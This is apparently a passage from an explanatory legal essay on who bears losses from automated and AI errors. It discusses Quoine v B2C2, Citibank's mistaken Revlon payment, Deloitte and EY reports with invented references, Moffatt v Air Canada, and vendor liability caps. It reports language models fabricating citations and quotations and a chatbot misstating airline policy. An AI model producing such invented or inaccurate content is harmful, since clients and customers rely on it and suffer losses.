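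Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have seen the trades as anything but the result of a fundamental error. B2C2's own reaction suggested that none could, since Boonen emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and did not think that using one meant accepting whatever it did in a breakdown. A court could refuse to undo the trade if B2C2 had already resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

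The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen thought afterwards. Both sides had chosen a way of trading that gave them no chance to review a price before it became binding, and the court would not add a review step.

The majority's approach offers certainty to firms that resell immediately, such as B2C2, whose software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. But a programmer can hardly ever know in advance that everyone who accepts a certain price will be mistaken, as Mance observed, so the defence of mistake would rarely succeed. His own test is easy to apply when a price is 250 times the market rate, but much harder when it is 20% too high.

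The majority's test also fits AI poorly. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* distinguishes programs like B2C2's from AI systems that can give different outputs for the same input. If an agent built on a language model offers ether at 10 bitcoin, perhaps nobody chose that price, and a court that looked for the developer's reasons for it would find none. The court could still ask what the person running the agent knew. A firm that notices its agent profiting from other people's errors and lets it continue would have the knowledge that Boonen lacked.

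### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August, it was supposed to send them $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them $894 million of its own money, the whole outstanding principal, which Revlon did not have to repay for another three years. The Second Circuit's *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022) explains how this happened.

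Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, so Citibank had to rebuild the loan in its software, Flexcube. The easiest way was to enter a full repayment and direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal Citibank account. Flexcube sent payments out of the bank by default. To override this, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, but they filled in only PRINCIPAL.

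An employee of Wipro, a contractor in India, entered the transaction, his team manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval, writing "Looks good, please proceed." The bank's manual explained that all three fields were necessary, but all three men believed that PRINCIPAL was enough, so their reviews confirmed only that the screen matched this mistaken belief. Someone who compared the screen with the manual could have caught the error.

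Flexcube then displayed a warning: "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank." The warning did not include the amount. The team manager knew the interest was supposed to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES". If the warning had shown that $901.8 million was about to be sent, rather than the expected $7.8 million, he would have had a good reason to stop.

He found the error himself at about nine the next morning, while reconciling the previous day's expected and actual payments. The bank first suspected a software fault and began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m. Lenders returned about $385 million. Ten investment managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. The loan had been trading at 20% to 30% of its face value, so the mistake had fully repaid a debt that lenders might not otherwise have recovered in full.

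People who receive money by mistake usually have to give it back, as Judge Park explained in a separate opinion in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022). New York law makes an exception called "discharge for value", which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor did not cause the mistake by misrepresentation and had no notice of it. The exception lets creditors treat a payment as final.

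The trial court applied this exception on 16 February 2021, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Judge Jesse Furman gave great weight to the amounts, which matched to the cent what each lender was owed. He also thought it reasonable for the lenders to believe that a bank as sophisticated as Citibank would not send almost $1 billion by accident. His judgment left Citibank with a loss of about $500 million. Revlon, whose debt the bank had paid, filed for bankruptcy in June 2022.

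The appeal judges set that judgment aside on 8 September 2022. They held that the exception covers only money to which the creditor is already entitled, and these lenders had no right to the principal until 2023. The judges also held that the lenders had enough warning signs to require an inquiry:

- Citibank had not sent the advance notice of early repayment that the loan agreement required.
- Revlon appeared to be deeply insolvent.
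- Revlon could have bought back some of the loan at a fraction of its face value.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had made an offer to other creditors to stop this same loan from falling due early.

The Second Circuit concluded that a prudent recipient who stood to lose money if the payment was a mistake would have called Citibank. The lenders did not call, so the court treated them as knowing what Citibank would have told them.

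Furman's view was defensible. Citibank's notices described the interest as "due", which would have been true only if Revlon was repaying the principal, and the appeal judges accepted that this suggested a genuine payment. Creditors also lose some certainty if they have to investigate surprising payments. But the exact amounts were weaker evidence than he thought. Citibank's staff had entered a full repayment, so the amounts would have matched what Revlon owed whether or not the staff meant to send the money.

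Citibank's carelessness did not defeat its claim, because New York courts have long let people recover mistaken payments no matter how negligent they were. The bank was still fortunate that the money went to identifiable investment firms, which a court quickly ordered not to dispose of it.

Citibank succeeded largely because Revlon's lenders had no right to early repayment. The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected Quoine's claim for unjust enrichment because B2C2 had valid contracts to sell ether at the abnormal price. On this reasoning, a firm whose software sends money to the wrong account has a better claim to recover it than a firm whose software trades at a bad price.

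### Invented references in paid reports

Generative AI did cause errors in two consulting reports, and in both cases the firms withdrew or corrected their work without a court ruling.

In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by Deloitte Australia reviewing the department's system for automatically penalising jobseekers. The department had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found other errors and alerted journalists. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations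 had not changed.

EY Canada recalled a 2025 report in May 2026. Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, wrote about it in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA. He cites an investigation, without naming who conducted it, that found invented material in up to 60% of the report's references. The report also contradicted itself about loyalty points. Its summary put the world market at more than $200 billion, with 30% to 50% of that, or $60 billion to $100 billion, unused. Later pages put the unused points alone at more than $200 billion. Ghani does not mention a paying client or a refund.

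Ghani assumes that both firms reviewed their reports too superficially, and he blames automation bias. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence of what the reviewers did. They may have read the arguments carefully and skipped the footnotes, since human authors often misquote sources but seldom invent them. As Ghani argues, firms designed traditional reviews to find human mistakes. Reviewers would have found the invented references by opening every cited work, and the error about loyalty points by comparing the totals.

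These errors were discovered after publication, when outsiders could read the reports. In the Australian case, the outsider also knew the subject well enough to doubt a reference. A bank's reconciliation file has no such readers, so an invented explanation in it could go unnoticed for much longer.

The Australian department received a corrected report and a partial refund. Such a refund does not cover losses from decisions the client based on the errors. To recover those losses, a client normally has to show that the firm broke its contract or failed to use proper care, and that this caused the losses.

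### A chatbot as the responsible party

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for a wrong answer from the chatbot on its website. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada denied liability, and the tribunal understood it to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

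This was a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts. But the airline's argument would raise a practical problem in any court, because a chatbot has no assets to pay damages. If the chatbot alone were responsible, the customer would bear the whole loss.

### How the grounds of responsibility differ

These disputes rest on different legal grounds, and careful checking does not protect a firm equally under all of them.

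| Ground | Main question | Value of careful checking | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Did the firm break a promise? | Little, if it promised a result | Quoine reversed trades it had called irreversible |
| Mistake | May the recipient keep the money? | Little, for the payer's claim | Citibank sought the return of its payment |
| Negligence | Did the firm take reasonable care? | Often decisive | Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information |
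| Professional duty | Did the adviser meet the standard of the profession? | Often decisive | Deloitte's report cited invented works, though no court ruled on it |

More than one ground can apply to a single error. In the earlier example, an AI agent relies on an expired fee agreement and overpays a broker €1,000 from a fund's account. The bank can ask the broker to return the money as a mistaken payment. If the bank has promised the fund to pay only what is due, the fund can also claim €1,000 from the bank, however carefully the reviewer worked. If the bank has promised only reasonable care, the fund has to show that the review was inadequate. The bank would then need its review records as evidence.

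A professional usually cannot meet the standard of care by showing that the software was generally good. An accountant hired to check a set of accounts has promised to use her own skill, so if she passes on an AI system's explanation without opening the invoice, she has not done the check the client paid for.

### What the vendor pays

A bank that has compensated its client may try to recover the money from the company that supplied the AI, but the contract between them often leaves little to recover. With some exceptions, OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 limited each side's total liability to what the customer had paid in the 12 months before the event, and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. They also made the customer responsible for checking the accuracy of the output. AI companies revise their terms, and large customers can negotiate different ones, so a particular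 bank's terms may differ.

Suppose a bank pays a vendor $300,000 a year for an AI agent, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The agent misdirects $4 million, and the bank recovers $1 million from the recipient. The vendor would owe at most $300,000 of the remaining $3 million, so the bank would bear at least $2.7 million. The bank might bear the full $3 million, because to claim anything it must show that the vendor broke the contract. One wrong output is probably not a breach if the contract did not require accurate output.

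An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims, may not help a bank recover its loss. Under its 2023 terms, OpenAI indemnified customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property. That would cover a publisher's copyright claim but not a payment to the wrong account. Customers also indemnified OpenAI against claims arising from applications they had built with its services. If a client sued OpenAI over an agent that a bank had built, the bank could therefore have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own loss.

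Vendors have a reasonable case for capping their liability. They cannot see whether a customer uses the model to classify $40 bank fees or to release $40 million, and a fault in one model could cause losses at thousands of customers on the same day. The bank controls how it uses the model, so it can prevent many of the losses at lower cost than the vendor can.

The argument is weaker for errors that only the vendor could have prevented. If a vendor changes a model without notice and the new version misreads account numbers, the bank has had no chance to test it. A low cap on liability gives the vendor little financial reason to warn its customers. A bank with enough bargaining power could accept the general cap but ask for a higher one for losses from unannounced changes. A smaller bank may have to buy insurance or keep the agent away from payments it cannot afford to lose.

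A liability cap generally binds only the parties who agreed to it. The fund in the earlier example has no contract with the AI vendor, so the vendor's cap does not reduce what the bank owes the fund. The bank can negotiate its own cap with the fund, but if that cap is higher than the vendor's, the bank bears the difference.

### Transactions by AI agents

No court appears to have ruled in 2026 on who bears the loss from a payment or trade made by an AI agent. Until one does, lawyers have to argue from cases like Quoine and Citibank.

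The approach in the Citibank appeal would be easier to apply to AI agents than the majority's approach in Quoine. The appeal judges asked what a prudent recipient would have done with the available information, whatever the actual recipients believed. That test would still apply to a firm whose software booked an incoming payment without any employee looking at it. The majority in Quoine asked what particular people knew, and if agents act on both sides of a trade, perhaps nobody knew anything relevant. The test Mance proposed in his dissent would avoid this problem, but the majority did not adopt it.

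It is also unclear how the law of mistake would treat an AI agent's payment. Citibank's staff held a false belief about where the principal was going. If an agent pays the wrong account and no employee has considered the payment, the bank would probably argue that it never intended to pay that recipient, but a recipient with some claim to the money might argue that this lack of intent is not a mistake.

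Trading firms can agree in advance on who bears some losses. For example, they could let either side cancel a trade within an hour if the price differs by more than 20% from an outside benchmark. Quoine had published a broader rule of this kind a month before the trades, but had not made it part of its agreement with B2C2.
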